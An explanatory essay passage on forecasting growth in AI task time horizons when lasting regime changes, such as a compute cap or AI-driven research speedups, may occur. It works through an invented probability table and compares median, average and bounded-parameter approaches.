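A conditional forecast leaves out how likely each condition is. Someone who has to make a single forecast can assign a probability to each regime and work out the range of outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that time horizons double every four months. Suppose also that at the start of each year there is a 20% chance of a lasting change, such as a cap on training compute, that lengthens the doubling time to 12 months. The table shows the possible outcomes after three years.

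| When the change comes | Probability | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not within three years | 51% | 9 | 512-fold |
| Start of the third year | 13% | 7 | 128-fold |
| Start of the second year | 16% | 5 | 32-fold |
| Start of the first year | 20% | 3 | 8-fold |

The median outcome is 512-fold growth, the same as a straight-line forecast. Yet there is a 49% chance of slower growth, and a one-in-five chance that horizons grow only eightfold. A forecaster who published only the median would seem to have ignored the possibility of a break.

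The median is also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the yearly chance of a change were 21% instead of 20%, the median would fall to 128-fold. Even at 20%, it would be below the straight line in the fourth year, at 1,024-fold compared with 4,096-fold. Averaging the doublings doesn't help much, because the result, 6.9 doublings or about 120-fold growth, is close to what happens in only one of the four cases.

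The effect on dates is just as uneven. If horizons start at 16 hours, they have an 80% chance of reaching a work-month within 17 months. In the remaining cases, the change comes at once and a work-month takes more than three years. Adding a single delay of a few months to the straight-line date to allow for policy would not describe either outcome.

A new regime can also speed progress up. Suppose there is an additional 10% chance at the start of each year that AI research by AI systems permanently shortens the doubling time to two months. Median growth over three years is still 512-fold, with a 44% chance of slower growth and a 22% chance of faster growth. But if the speedup comes at the start of the first year, the horizon doubles 18 times and grows about 260,000-fold. The 10% chance raises average growth to about 29,000-fold. A shortage of chips, money or measurable tasks might stop such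 growth well before the three years end, so the average depends mostly on how long the forecaster assumes the fast regime lasts.

METR's findings at Anthropic make it hard to rule out faster growth. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident in that conclusion.

The probabilities have little evidence behind them. METR's record since 2019 contains one widely accepted change in growth, around 2024, which implies about a 14% chance of a change each year. That change was a speedup, so the record contains no slowdown from which to estimate the chance or size of another. The forecaster has to rely on judgment about laws, markets and developers, and should show how the result changes with different probabilities.

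Tabor, in *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, makes the more basic objection that models of this kind let the economy switch only among a fixed list of regimes, so nothing can happen in them that the modeler didn't foresee. He and the economist Roman Frydman instead set bounds within which a model's parameters can change, without assigning probabilities to the changes. For time horizons, the bounds could be doubling times of two and 12 months, which would allow anything from 8-fold to 260,000-fold growth over three years. That range is too wide for most decisions. A forecaster can narrow it by using probabilities, as long as she leaves some probability for changes that aren't on her list.
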